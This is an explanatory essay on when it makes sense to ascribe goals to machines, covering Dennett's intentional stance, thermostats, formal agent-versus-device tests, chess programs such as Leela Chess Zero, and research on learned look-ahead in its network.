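# Can an algorithm want something? The intentional stance and selection for usefulness

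## What it means to say that a machine wants something

People often explain what a machine does by saying what it wants. A phone wants an update, and of a chess computer almost anyone will say that "the program wants to win". The American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024) spent much of his career on the question of when people are right to talk like this. His answer, which goes back to *Intentional Systems* (1971), is that they are right when the talk predicts: when treating the machine as a rational agent with beliefs and desires lets an observer foresee what it will do. Dennett called this method of prediction the intentional stance. (Philosophers use "intentional" for the way a thought is about something. The word does not mean "on purpose" here.)

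Someone who says that a chess program wants to win could mean any of three things. They could mean that the program feels a desire, as a thirsty person does. They could mean that some state inside the program represents winning and guides its choice of moves. Or they could mean only that its moves consistently work toward checkmate, whatever the opponent does.

The pattern is the easiest of these to check, because it only requires watching the system. A system wants an outcome *in the behavioural sense* if it reliably brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite obstacles, whatever the mechanism and whether or not it feels anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, the most widely held theory of desire also leaves feeling out and treats dispositions to act as the only essential ingredient. On this theory, if Nora desires tea, that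 is because she is disposed to get herself some, and her pleasant thoughts about tea are side effects. Whether any machine has feelings is a separate question, and we can predict a machine's behaviour without answering it.

Philosophers disagree about how much a machine's internal workings matter to whether it wants something. To *ascribe* a goal to a system is to describe it as having one without taking a side in that disagreement.

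### Three ways to predict an alarm clock

An engineer could predict when an alarm clock set for seven will ring by using its materials and the laws of physics to work out how fast the spring unwinds and how the teeth of the wheels engage. This method, called the physical stance, works in principle for everything, but hardly anyone would take the trouble for an alarm clock.

Most owners of an alarm clock take the design stance. They assume that the clock works as its makers intended, look at the dial, and expect a bell at seven. Dennett (1981) points out in *True Believers* that they don't need to know whether the case holds brass wheels or silicon chips. This method works only for behaviour that the makers planned. In Dennett's example, only physics would help the owners predict what the clock would do if it were pumped full of liquid helium.

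The owner can also take the intentional stance and say that the clock wants to wake its owner at seven and believes that the time is 6:59, so it will ring in a minute. This prediction is correct, but the owner could already make it by reading the dial. Ascribing the desire also leads to false predictions. A simple clock will ring in an empty room, and if the owner sleeps through the bell, it will run down and do nothing further, although something that wanted a person awake would probably try again.

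A hotel porter who has promised to wake a guest at seven shows what each step of Dennett's method contributes. The observer first assumes that the porter is rational, then works out which beliefs the porter ought to have. These include every truth that bears on the porter's interests and that the porter could have learned from experience, so the porter knows the time and the room number but probably not how many people in the lobby wear glasses. False beliefs need a special explanation, usually one that starts from true beliefs. For example, the porter might go to the wrong door because the register, which is normally right, had a mistake in it.

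The next step is to attribute desires. Dennett starts with the basic ones that nearly everybody has, such as survival, food, comfort and the avoidance of pain, and adds whatever the person sees as a means to them. The porter wants to keep the job and therefore wants the guest awake. The last step is to predict that the porter will do whatever serves those desires, given the porter's beliefs. The porter will knock at seven and, if nobody answers, will knock harder, then telephone, then perhaps fetch the master key. A porter who has seen the guest at breakfast will do none of this. An observer could make these predictions in a few seconds without knowing anything about the porter's brain.

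An observer taking the intentional stance assumes that the agent is ideally rational, then makes allowances as needed for tiredness or a poor memory. The observer can rarely predict one exact act this way. They will not learn which shares a trader is about to buy, but they may have good grounds for predicting that the trader will not buy utilities today.

The intentional stance is also too easy to apply. Dennett found that it works a little even on lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting the best path to the ground. He then tried it on the lectern in front of him. If the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there, the stance correctly predicts that it won't move. Dennett refused to count the lectern as having beliefs and desires, because everyone already knew it would stay where it was and he had chosen the belief and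 the desire to match. With people, animals and computers, the stance lets observers make predictions that they often have no other practical way to make.

### Patterns that are real without being parts

A sceptic may wonder whether a goal is anything at all if it is neither a feeling nor a component an engineer could point to. Dennett (1991) used a picture made of dots to answer this question in *Real Patterns*.

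The picture has ten rows of ninety dots. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so a viewer sees five black bars. Dennett made several copies and added a different amount of random noise to each. Sending such a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, one for each dot. One can instead send the rule, "ten black, ten white", with a list of the exceptions. Ten bits are enough to identify any of the 900 dots, so if nine dots are wrong, the list takes about ninety bits and the rule a few more. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, a list like this would take more than 900 bits, but an efficient code can still convey the exceptions in roughly 730. If half are wrong, the bars have disappeared and no code saves any bits on average.

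Dennett bases his definition of a real pattern on this arithmetic. Data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full listing, even if nobody has found that description yet. A rule that compresses the data also helps predict them. Someone who knows the rule can bet on the next dot and come out ahead, so long as they allow for some errors.

Dennett thought that beliefs and desires compress behaviour in the same way, on a far larger scale. In *True Believers* he imagined Martians so good at physics that they could predict human affairs particle by particle, without supposing that anyone wanted anything. A Martian and a human overhear Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking the caller, who is coming home early with the boss, to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that within the hour a car will stop on the drive and two people will get out, one of them holding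 a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction by calculating every junction and near-collision along the road, but misses that the car and the wine would very probably still have come if the traffic had been different. That stability across different routes is a fact about the world, and we can describe it in a sentence by saying what people want.

The argument separates Dennett from people who regard goals as useful fictions. Physicists sometimes treat the Earth and the Moon as single points of mass to simplify calculations, though a fuller account of the forces would be more accurate. Dennett thinks goals are different, because an observer who keeps to the fuller account misses the pattern. Observers can choose whether to take the intentional stance, but not whether it succeeds. Dennett contrasts this with astrology, whose followers see patterns everywhere. He says that people have got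 rich by selling those patterns but never by betting on them.

Jerry Fodor, another American philosopher, objected from the opposite direction. He held that beliefs and desires are real only if the brain contains structures that match them, which he described as formulas in a "language of thought". Dennett accepted that such structures might exist but denied that orderly behaviour requires them. A bird's wing conforms to the principles of aerodynamics even though they aren't written anywhere in the bird. Similarly, a brain could follow a good rule of reasoning without containing a statement of that rule.

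Dennett accepted that, on this view, two observers might interpret the same person differently, both predict well over many years, and still disagree about one momentous decision. He held that there may then be no deeper fact about which of them had found the person's real desires. Machines raise a milder and more practical version of the problem, because two goals can fit everything a system has done so far and still lead to different predictions in an untried situation.

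### Does there have to be something inside?

Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and desires if and only if ascribing them predicts its behaviour well enough. An interpretationist may be curious about the system's internal mechanism, but will not stop ascribing beliefs to the system after learning how it works.

Representationalism is the view that beliefs and desires must be internal states that stand for things and cause behaviour. A representationalist treats successful prediction as a sign of such states, and will stop attributing beliefs and desires if the states turn out to be missing.

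Dennett was an interpretationist, but he also called himself a kind of realist because he held that belief is an objective matter. Most philosophers of mind lean against interpretationism, according to *Belief* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The same entry describes a case that favours Dennett, in which an alien named Rudolfo arrives and becomes a tax lawyer, a football fan and an activist for the Democratic Party. Nobody knows what is in his head, yet it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. A representationalist can reply that this seems natural only because people tacitly assume that nothing could practise tax law for years without some inner record of the rules. If so, the case shows that people readily ascribe beliefs, but it doesn't settle what a belief is.

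Looking inside a system does not end the argument either, because even simple things can have inner states that represent something. Certain marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field and so guide them down, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. The philosopher Fred Dretske counted the magnets as a representational system because their function is to indicate where the safe water is. But he denied that the bacteria have beliefs in the full sense, which he thought required many such systems working together, shaped in part by learning. He considered exactly how many to be a matter of terminology.

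In *Can AI systems have free will?*, the philosopher Christian List (2025) treats the success of the intentional stance as evidence that a system is an agent, not as what makes it one. Similarly, a driving licence is good evidence that its holder can drive, but it is not the ability itself. This approach suits work on actual machines because an investigator can start with the behaviour that an ascribed goal predicts, then use other methods to find out what produces it. That order is useful with language models, where philosophers are now having the same dispute about belief.

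### Where the pattern comes from

Most physical systems do not behave as though they want anything, so when one does, its behavior needs explaining. Dennett's short explanation was that people built thermostats to be easy to understand from the intentional stance, and evolution shaped human beings to believe and want roughly what they ought to. He considered this true but uninformative, because it leaves out how the machinery works. It is more useful than he allowed for identifying a system's goal, because it directs attention to the effects for which the system was selected over its rivals.

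*Grokking the Intentional Stance* (jbkjr, 2021), a summary of Dennett for people who work on AI safety, argues that heavily selected systems are more likely to be coherent, and that the intentional stance describes coherent systems well. This is because, when circumstances vary, a variant that achieves the favoured effect only in easy conditions will lose to one that also achieves it in hard ones. After enough rounds, the survivors reach the same result from many starting points and despite obstacles, so they want that result in the behavioural sense.

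In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection, often shortened to variation, differential success and inheritance. The members of a population must vary, some variants must survive or reproduce better than others, and offspring must resemble their parents, so that the traits that helped carry over to the next generation. None of these conditions refers to genes, or even to life.

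Evolution is therefore only one of several processes that select. Designers test different versions of a device and carry the best one into the next model, though unlike evolution they can also look ahead and build something no one has tried. Markets select when buyers support some products and let others fail, and when firms copy whatever sold. Training, the process that produces most current AI systems, repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside a model to strengthen behaviour that scores well. It meets Lewontin's conditions only loosely, because it usually adjusts a single model rather than a population of parents and offspring. All four processes still exert selection pressure, since they keep or strengthen some variants over others because of what those variants do.

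Knowing who or what selected a machine gives a clue to its goal, which sometimes differs from the goal people had in mind. Buyers of alarm clocks hope to wake up, but by paying for one clock and returning another, they have only been able to reward clocks that ring at the set time. Alarm clocks therefore ring reliably at that time, even in an empty bedroom.

Selection explains why a goal has fitted a system's behaviour so far, but it guarantees much less about the system's future behaviour. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this point in a reply to jbkjr. An observer may have predicted a system well in every situation so far and still need some reason to expect the predictions to hold in a very different one. Shah and jbkjr then agreed that this reason has to come from elsewhere, for instance from knowledge of how the system works inside.

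Two questions therefore apply to any claim that a machine wants something. What does the supposed goal help us predict that a simpler description does not? And what selected the behaviour? Saying that the alarm clock wants to wake its owner adds no correct predictions to those we can make by reading the dial. Its makers and buyers selected its behaviour, and they were satisfied with a bell that rang at the right time.

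## The thermostat: when is a goal worth ascribing?

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is cold and off once the room is warm. If someone opens a window in January, the heating comes on again. Because it responds to the results of its own actions, a thermostat looks more like it wants something than an alarm clock does, which rings at seven whatever happens in the bedroom. For about eighty years, philosophers and engineers have used thermostats and similar devices to argue about how little a machine needs before it makes sense to ascribe a goal to it.

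### Purpose as the correction of errors

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be by the time a shell reached it. The project failed, but according to Andrew Pickering in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, it led Wiener to think of purposeful systems as ones that act to close a gap. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), which Wiener and Bigelow wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, argues that purposeful behaviour requires negative feedback, in which the remaining distance from the goal controls what the system does next.

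A torpedo that seeks its target has a purpose in this sense, because signals from the target correct its course. So does a thermostat, because the difference between the temperature and the setting controls the switch. A clock has no purpose of this kind, although its makers had one in building it, because its hands are not heading for any final position.

The definition also implies that a system can fail by overcorrecting. If each correction overshoots, the next one has to be larger, and the system swings more and more widely until it misses the goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw this pattern in patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. When such a patient lifts a glass of water, the hand swings further from side to side as it nears the mouth, and the water spills.

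Feedback was an awkward criterion for purpose. A snake strikes at a frog too quickly for its eyes to correct the movement, but the three men wanted to call the strike purposeful. They therefore required only that signals from the goal arrive at some time, possibly before the movement starts. Their definition of behaviour was also very broad, covering any change in an object relative to its surroundings. The philosopher Richard Taylor pointed out in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950) that a still object "behaves" on this definition whenever the things around it move.

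### Three beliefs and one goal

In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) asked what people gain by talking about a machine's beliefs and goals. He called ascribing a belief or a want to a machine *legitimate* when it expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. He called it *useful* when it helps people understand the machine's structure, predict or explain its behaviour, or repair or improve it.

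McCarthy used the thermostat to show that ascribing beliefs and goals to a machine can be legitimate without being very useful. His thermostat turns the heat off when the room is a degree above the setting, turns it on when the room is a degree below, and otherwise leaves it alone. He ascribed to it three possible beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot, or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. He ascribed no other beliefs to it, not even about whether the heat is on. McCarthy admitted that nobody needs these beliefs to understand a thermostat, and that he was partly trying to provoke people who thought such talk was sloppy.

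McCarthy found this language more useful when the heating in his own house went wrong. It was too hot upstairs, and he wondered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was cold there, or the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed the water was cold. In fact, a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. A plumber would check a different part for each explanation. McCarthy saw the same advantage in time-sharing systems, the programs that divided one large computer among many users. If such a system refuses to run someone's program, perhaps it believes that the user has no time left, or that the program has just run. An operator can often test these guesses knowing very little about the code.

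Even a programmer with the complete code may need to describe a machine in terms of goals. The machine's state at a given moment may be hard to observe, and a simulation of the machine and its surroundings could be a billion times too slow.

McCarthy wanted the beliefs ascribed to a machine to be reasonably consistent and to come from observation, communication or earlier beliefs. The machine should also mostly do what it believes will achieve its goals. If two sets of beliefs account for the behaviour equally well, he preferred the smaller one, so a stone that never does anything gets no beliefs. Complexity alone does not justify ascribing beliefs. A car is more complex than a thermostat, but McCarthy found it hard to think of anything that a car believes.

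### Adding an eye, an ear and a fuel bill

Dennett thought it was too generous to credit a simple thermostat with even a belief about the room. The same mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, without any internal change, if someone attached it to different equipment. He suggested describing its belief as "the A is too F", where only its connections to the equipment determine what A and F stand for.

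Dennett then imagined improving the thermostat. Its owners give it an eye that can recognise people huddled and shivering, and an ear so they can tell it they are cold. They teach it some geography, so it can work out that a room in Winnipeg in December is probably chilly. They also give it more to do, such as choosing the fuel, buying it from the cheapest reliable dealer and checking the weather stripping around the doors. With each addition, it gets harder to think of another job the device could do without internal changes. Eventually "the room is too cold" is practically the only interpretation left. Dennett saw "no magic moment" at which the device starts to represent the world, only a long series of small steps from the thermostat to human beings.

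Dennett was mainly interested here in what the device's states are about, but the same additions make its goal more useful for prediction. Someone who knows only that the improved device wants a warm room can guess that it will order fuel before a cold spell and look for draughts if the room won't heat up. Listing these responses would take much longer. The simple thermostat has only one response, and if the boiler breaks, it keeps calling for heat.

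Ascribing a goal to the simple thermostat can also mislead. If someone puts a hot lamp under it, the heating goes off and everyone in the room gets cold. An observer who thought the thermostat wanted a warm room would have predicted that the heating would stay on. It would be more accurate to say that it wants a warm sensor. Makers and buyers had little reason to distinguish the two goals, because they tested and used thermostats on walls where the sensor was about as warm as the room. The improved device might get this case right, since it could see the people shivering.

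### When a goal is shorter than a list

If a thermostat can have a goal, it may seem that anything can. Dennett excluded the lectern because ascribing it a desire to stay put gives us no new predictions. But by that test, a thermostat would have a goal for its owner and none for an engineer who understands it fully and can predict it without one. Dennett found that result intolerable. One way to avoid it is to compare the lengths of the descriptions with and without the goal, which don't depend on how clever the observer is.

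Suppose a system can face *n* situations and has two possible responses to each. A full table of its responses takes *n* bits, one for each situation. Alternatively, we can state a goal and predict that the system will choose whichever response serves it. Suppose stating the goal takes 50 bits, however many situations there are.

For a switch with one situation, the table takes 1 bit and the goal takes 50. For a system with 1,000 situations, the table takes 1,000 bits and the goal still takes 50. Predictions based on the goal will probably be wrong in some situations, and the observer has to list these errors, like the wrong dots in Dennett's picture. At ten bits each, 20 errors bring the total to 250 bits. The goal remains the shorter description until there are about 95 errors. The lectern has only one possible response, so its table takes no bits and no goal can be shorter.

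A goal is worth ascribing only if it can be stated more briefly than the *shortest* mechanical description anyone can find, and for a simple thermostat it probably can't. If a thermostat distinguishes 1,000 temperatures, its goal seems much shorter to state than a full table of its responses, but an engineer could replace the table with the rule "heat on below 19 degrees". Picking one threshold out of 1,000 temperatures takes about ten bits, and the form of the rule takes a few more, so the rule is at least as short as any statement of the goal.

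### Agent or device?

Three researchers turned this comparison into a calculation. Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, asked how probable it is that a system is an agent, given only its behaviour. They described a "device" by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an "agent" by the goal that it pursues. They then applied Bayes' rule, which tells an observer how far to shift toward whichever hypothesis predicted the evidence better:

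P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

Here A is the probability that the agent descriptions gave to the system's actual behaviour, averaged over all the goals under consideration. D is the same figure for the device descriptions. The formula assumes that the observer initially considered agents and devices equally likely. If A is one in a thousand and D is one in a million, the probability that the system is an agent is 99.9%.

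Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moved around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device description specified the triangle's next move from its last move and whatever was in front of it. With 24 such combinations and four possible moves, there are more than 100 trillion possible devices. An agent description specified one balloon as the goal and predicted that the triangle would take the shortest route to it. Both kinds of description allowed for occasional errors. The researchers steered the triangle along various paths and scored each kind of description by how badly it predicted them. Each extra point means that the description made the path about 2.7 times less probable.

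| What the triangle did | Device score | Agent score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turned whenever it faced a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Headed for one balloon, then for another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
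| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device (92%) |

The detour to the blue balloon still counted as an agent's behaviour because a device would have had trouble reaching it at all. For the triangle that turned at walls, a simple reaction to walls predicts its moves just as well as an apparent desire to avoid them. The 92% for the random path is easy to misread because both descriptions predicted the path badly. The method has no "neither" option, so it chose the description that did slightly less badly.

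The result depends on which agents the observer considers. For the path toward two balloons, the researchers had to allow for agents that change goals to get the score of 30.3. With agents that keep one goal throughout, the score was 92.1 and the device would have won easily. The wall-follower could never have counted as an agent that avoids walls, because the only goals on the list were the four balloons.

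The same paper informally compares a stone, a thermostat and a game-playing program. Newton's laws explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, but a goal of reaching the ground doesn't. The thermostat is a borderline case because the rule "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting". The program is the part of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go player, that can choose good moves without searching ahead. It only reacts to the position on the board, as a thermostat reacts to the temperature. But a mechanical description of it is a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short. A purely reactive system can therefore be well worth describing by its goal, although finding the goals of trained networks takes further methods.

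### A goal for every behaviour

Simon McGregor, who worked on the triangle experiments, later helped to prove that almost nothing follows from the fact that a goal fits a system's behaviour. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) start with a system's policy, the rule by which it chooses an action in each situation. They then look for an imaginary world in which that policy would be the best way to succeed. This world, which doesn't have to resemble the real one, represents what the system supposedly believes and wants.

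They prove that such a world exists for every system. For a machine that acts at random, it could be a world where nothing the machine does affects its chances, so any behaviour is as good as any other. This reading is trivial because it would fit every other machine too.

A stricter test requires that the system's policy be the *only* best one in some world. McGregor and colleagues prove that the systems that pass are exactly the deterministic ones, which always respond in the same way to the same history. A system that acts at random in effect mixes several fixed policies. If the mixture is the best possible, each of those policies must be just as good, so the mixture cannot be the only best one. For a deterministic system, the proof builds a world in which any departure from the system's actual behaviour permanently ruins its chances. The lectern passes this test if we ascribe to it the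 belief that moving even once would permanently ruin its chances of getting what it wants.

The intentional stance survives this proof, which only rules out using fit alone as evidence of a goal. To describe the world in the proof, an observer has to write down the right action for every situation. That takes at least as many bits as the table of responses, so ascribing the goal doesn't make the description any shorter. The three researchers doubt that such a belief would ever help explain a real agent, and they acknowledge that their framework can't yet identify which ascriptions are better.

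Suppose a robot has to deliver one parcel and can't tell whether its first attempt worked. There is a 90% chance that it did. If it did, turning left would deliver a second, unnecessary parcel. If it didn't, turning right would deliver the first. The robot should turn right, because its choice matters only if the first attempt failed. To an observer, the robot will seem certain that the attempt failed, even though it probably succeeded. McGregor and colleagues also prove that an observer can always use Bayes' rule to update the beliefs ascribed to an ideal agent of this kind, provided the observer also assumes at every step that the agent has not yet succeeded. They call this "value-laden filtering". An observer therefore can't cleanly separate what a system believes from what it wants by looking at its behaviour alone.

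### What the observer contributes

How confident an observer should be that a system is an agent depends partly on what they believed beforehand. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the agent description gave that path about 940 times the probability that the device description did. An observer who began with even odds should be 99.9% sure that the triangle is an agent, while one who began by thinking devices 10,000 times more likely should give it only about a 9% chance. The long detour to the blue balloon favours the agent description by almost 100,000 to one, which would bring the second observer, starting from the same odds, to about 91%.

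The language of description is harder to deal with, because a program's length depends on the programming language. In the most general version of their method, Orseau and colleagues consider every possible computer program and halve a description's weight for each extra bit of length. If the language has a ready-made instruction for "find the best action", the description of a goal is very short. Otherwise the observer must also spell out how to plan, which makes the description longer.

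More evidence doesn't remove this dependence. If devices can be any program, one of them consists of a planner with a goal attached. The device description can therefore never do worse than the agent description by more than the number of bits needed to write the planner, however long anyone watches. Giving less weight to slow programs loosens this limit, but it penalizes devices for computing time without penalizing agents for planning, so nearly everything may look like an agent. The researchers suggest compensating by counting each bit of the goal twice. That is a choice about the method, and no observation of the system could show that two is the right factor.

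*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that every judgement about agency depends on choices like these. An observer has to decide where the system ends, which causes to consider, what counts as pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system, and proposes looking instead at how a system processes information.

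The objection is serious for anyone who thinks a goal must be something inside the machine, but it matters less to someone who wants predictions. Speed also depends on a frame of reference. A passenger sitting still on a train is moving fast relative to someone on the platform, yet the two can agree on all the facts once each has stated their frame. Similarly, two observers who agree on the candidate goals, the starting odds and the language will calculate the same probability for the same behaviour.

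Whether a goal is worth ascribing to a thermostat may depend mostly on how many thermostats the observer has in mind. McCarthy noted that across all possible thermostats, the ascribed beliefs vary less than the mechanisms that measure the temperature. An engineer with one simple model can predict it from its switching temperature. A heating installer who deals with dozens of models would need a different rule for each. Some of these models start early on cold mornings so that the house is warm by seven, and "it wants the house warm by seven" covers all of them, including ones the installer has never opened.

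## The chess program: goals nobody wrote down, and goals with narrow limits

A simple thermostat has one response to the cold, so its owner can predict what it will do without mentioning a goal. A chess program has to find good moves in positions nobody has seen before, so its opponent has more to gain from thinking about what it wants. Dennett used a chess computer as his first example of the intentional stance in 1971.

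### One move, predicted three ways

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) includes a puzzle in which White has only one way to win. White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. Suppose White is Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess program built around a neural network, and Black wants to know what it will play.

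Black would have to trace electrical charges through the computer until a move appeared on the screen if using the physical stance, or work through the program's arithmetic if using the design stance. Leela's network contains about 109 million adjustable numbers. Using each once, at one a second, would take almost three and a half years, and the calculation applies many of them separately to each of the 64 squares. The full program also repeats this calculation for the positions it reaches as it searches ahead.

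From the intentional stance, Black assumes that White wants to win and looks for White's best move. A decent player could find the knight move in a few minutes, and Leela's network chooses it. According to *Intentional Systems*, predicting a program's moves this way was already a human opponent's best hope of winning in 1971, because the best programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the code. Anyone who refused to treat the machine as a rational opponent could only "accept its checkmates".

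In most positions, Leela's move is harder to predict. Several moves may be about equally good, or the observer may be a weaker player than Leela and miss the best one. Anyone who could always predict Leela's next move could play as well as Leela by making the moves they predicted.

Yet a beginner can predict that Leela will win. Its network has a rating above 2600 on the chess website Lichess, even without searching ahead. The standard rating formula gives a player's expected score per game as 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is the player's lead in rating points. A lead of 1,000 points, such as 2600 against 1600, gives an expected score of 0.997, or about 997 points from 1,000 games. The beginner doesn't need to foresee a single move, because many different routes lead to the same result, as with Mrs Gardner's bottle of wine.

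Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world, was in a similar position when he played AlphaGo in 2016. Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, points out that Lee could not base his predictions on how the program worked, only on what a rational opponent would do to win. One of AlphaGo's moves surprised him because it looked irrational, but AlphaGo won the match by four games to one.

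### The queen that came out early

The designer of a chess program once criticized a rival program to Dennett by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The queen is the most powerful piece, and a player who brings it out too soon often wastes moves rescuing it. The remark was useful because opponents could usually count on chasing the program's queen around the board. The program represented many things explicitly, but none of its representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early".

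In *Inexplicit Information*, the philosopher Robert Cummins (1986) agreed with Dennett that such descriptions are useful even when nothing inside the program matches them, but asked how they relate to what the program does represent. He imagined several programs that would all fit the designer's remark.

One chess program often brings its queen out early, even though it considers its least valuable pieces first and moves the queen only if no other move scores well enough. Its designer tuned the scoring for the later stages of the game, when aggressive moves are worth a lot. Pawns and knights have few aggressive moves in the opening, so the program keeps rejecting their moves and moving the queen instead.

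Another program has poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit this weakness until only the queen can protect the program's knights. Cummins noted that in this case, bringing the queen out is really the *opponent's* goal.

A third program contains the instruction "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denied that even this program believes it should deploy its queen early. The program represents the positions of the pieces and can reason from them, but it only executes the instruction. It can't use the instruction as a premise or revise it in light of evidence. Similarly, a rubber band stretches when someone pulls it, without representing any rule about stretching.

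These differences would show up in new conditions. Against weak opponents, the program with poor tactics would probably never be lured into bringing its queen out early. Giving less weight to aggression would keep the queen at home in the program with badly tuned scoring, but wouldn't affect the one with the explicit instruction. An observer who knows only that a program "thinks it should get its queen out early" can't tell which of these changes would work.

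Bringing the queen out early is also a weak case of wanting in the behavioural sense. A program that wanted its queen out would clear a path if its own pawns were in the way, and we have no reason to expect that from either the badly tuned program or the one with poor tactics. The habit loses games, so nobody would have selected it for its own sake. It is a side effect of features the designers chose for other reasons. There is better evidence that a good chess program wants to win, because it finds ways around whatever its opponent does, and its designers discarded the versions that lost.

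### Only following instructions

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow rejects all talk of computers wanting things in *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a reply to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thinks of a computer as a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a device that reads and writes symbols according to fixed, simple rules. In his view, such a machine has no desires and only follows its instructions. Fortnow grants that simple instructions can produce behaviour too complex for anyone to analyse, citing Rice's theorem as one reason. But he argues that failing to understand an algorithm is not evidence that it wants anything.

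Rice's theorem is about what programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. It states that if some programs have a given property of input-output behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

Chess can illustrate the proof. Suppose someone had a checker that could tell whether any given program plays legal chess. They could take any program P and write a new program that runs P and then, if P finishes, plays legal chess. The new program plays legal chess if and only if P finishes. The checker could therefore be used to tell whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

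The theorem does not rule out proofs about a particular program. Leela's network always finishes after a fixed number of steps, and chess has a finite number of positions. In principle, someone could test every position to find out whether the network ever misses a checkmate in one move. In practice they can't, because there are more than 10^44 positions.

Fortnow is right that complexity isn't evidence of desire. A program that prints noise can be as hard to analyse as Leela, and ascribing a goal to it wouldn't help us predict anything. But we ascribe a goal to Leela because a very short description lets us predict how its games will end. That description can be true even though Leela only follows instructions.

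Dennett used the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life to show how two such descriptions can both be true. The game has a grid of cells, each of which is on or off and has eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell stays as it is if exactly two of its neighbours are on. If exactly three are on, the cell will be on at the next tick, and otherwise it will be off. This rule determines everything that happens on the grid.

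People who watch the grid soon start to talk about patterns instead of single cells. A "glider" is a pattern of five cells that moves diagonally, and an "eater" is a pattern that can destroy a glider in four ticks. Predicting where a glider will go is much quicker than calculating every cell, but riskier, because stray debris can break the glider up. People have built working computers out of such patterns, so a large enough grid could run a chess program that defends its king while every cell follows Conway's rule.

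One reader of *Computers Don't Want* asked whether Fortnow thinks brains do something fundamentally different from computation. If they don't, the argument from simple instructions would count against human desires too. Fortnow could answer that human desires involve feeling, but that would be a separate argument. He also writes that seemingly goal-directed behaviour is a property of an AI system's training, not evidence of independent agency. Training does explain where the behaviour came from, as breeding explains why a sheepdog herds sheep. But the dog's owner can still predict what it will do by assuming that it wants to keep the flock together.

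### Labels and lookup tables

The AI researcher Drew McDermott made an earlier, more practical version of Fortnow's complaint that people substitute metaphor for mechanism. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), he criticised programmers who gave parts of their code names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL and then credited the program with understanding or goals. He suggested that they use a name like G0034 instead and see whether they could still convince anyone of what that part did.

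The claim that Leela wants to win passes this test. If someone replaced every name in its code with a meaningless string, it would play the same moves, and its opponents would predict them in the same way. The same claim about a program that moved at random would fail, even if the program's main procedure were named WIN.

The philosopher Ned Block raised a harder problem in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). He argued that a machine could behave perfectly without doing any reasoning. He imagined one that holds a conversation by looking up each reply in a vast store of sensible conversations. People might take it for an intelligent person, but Block thought that all the intelligence it showed would belong to the programmers who had filled the store.

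A chess player could work in the same way. Chess involves no chance or hidden information, so there is always a best strategy that depends only on the current position. A table listing the right move for every position would play perfectly. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026) describes a small real example, a neural network for two chess endgames that is just a table in which each row matches one exact position.

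An opponent facing a perfect table should still predict its play by assuming that it wants to win. In the behavioural sense it does want to win, as long as the position is in the table. An interpretationist can accept this, while a representationalist will deny that the table has any desires, though the two can agree about every move it will make.

The lack of reasoning would matter if the game changed. If knights moved slightly differently, much of the table would be useless, whereas a program that works out the consequences of its moves might cope after a small correction. A common way to compute the table's moves is retrograde analysis, which works backwards from checkmates, so the reasoning is finished before play begins. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming* uses this method to check the endgame results.

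Leela can't be a table of this kind, because 109 million numbers are far too few to store a move for each of 10^44 positions. It must have learned something that carries over from one position to another. That might be a way of looking ahead or a huge collection of rules of thumb, such as "attack two pieces at once with a knight". It is hard to tell which from its moves alone, so researchers have looked inside the network.

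### Looking ahead inside Leela

Leela's network processes a position in 15 layers and keeps a separate set of numbers for each square of the board. Jenner and colleagues studied the network without the search that normally accompanies it. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, since these were more likely to require looking ahead. If we count each player's turn as one move, the knight's jump to g6 in their example is the first move and the rook's checkmate on h4 is the third. The researchers wanted to know whether the network used information about the third move when it chose the first.

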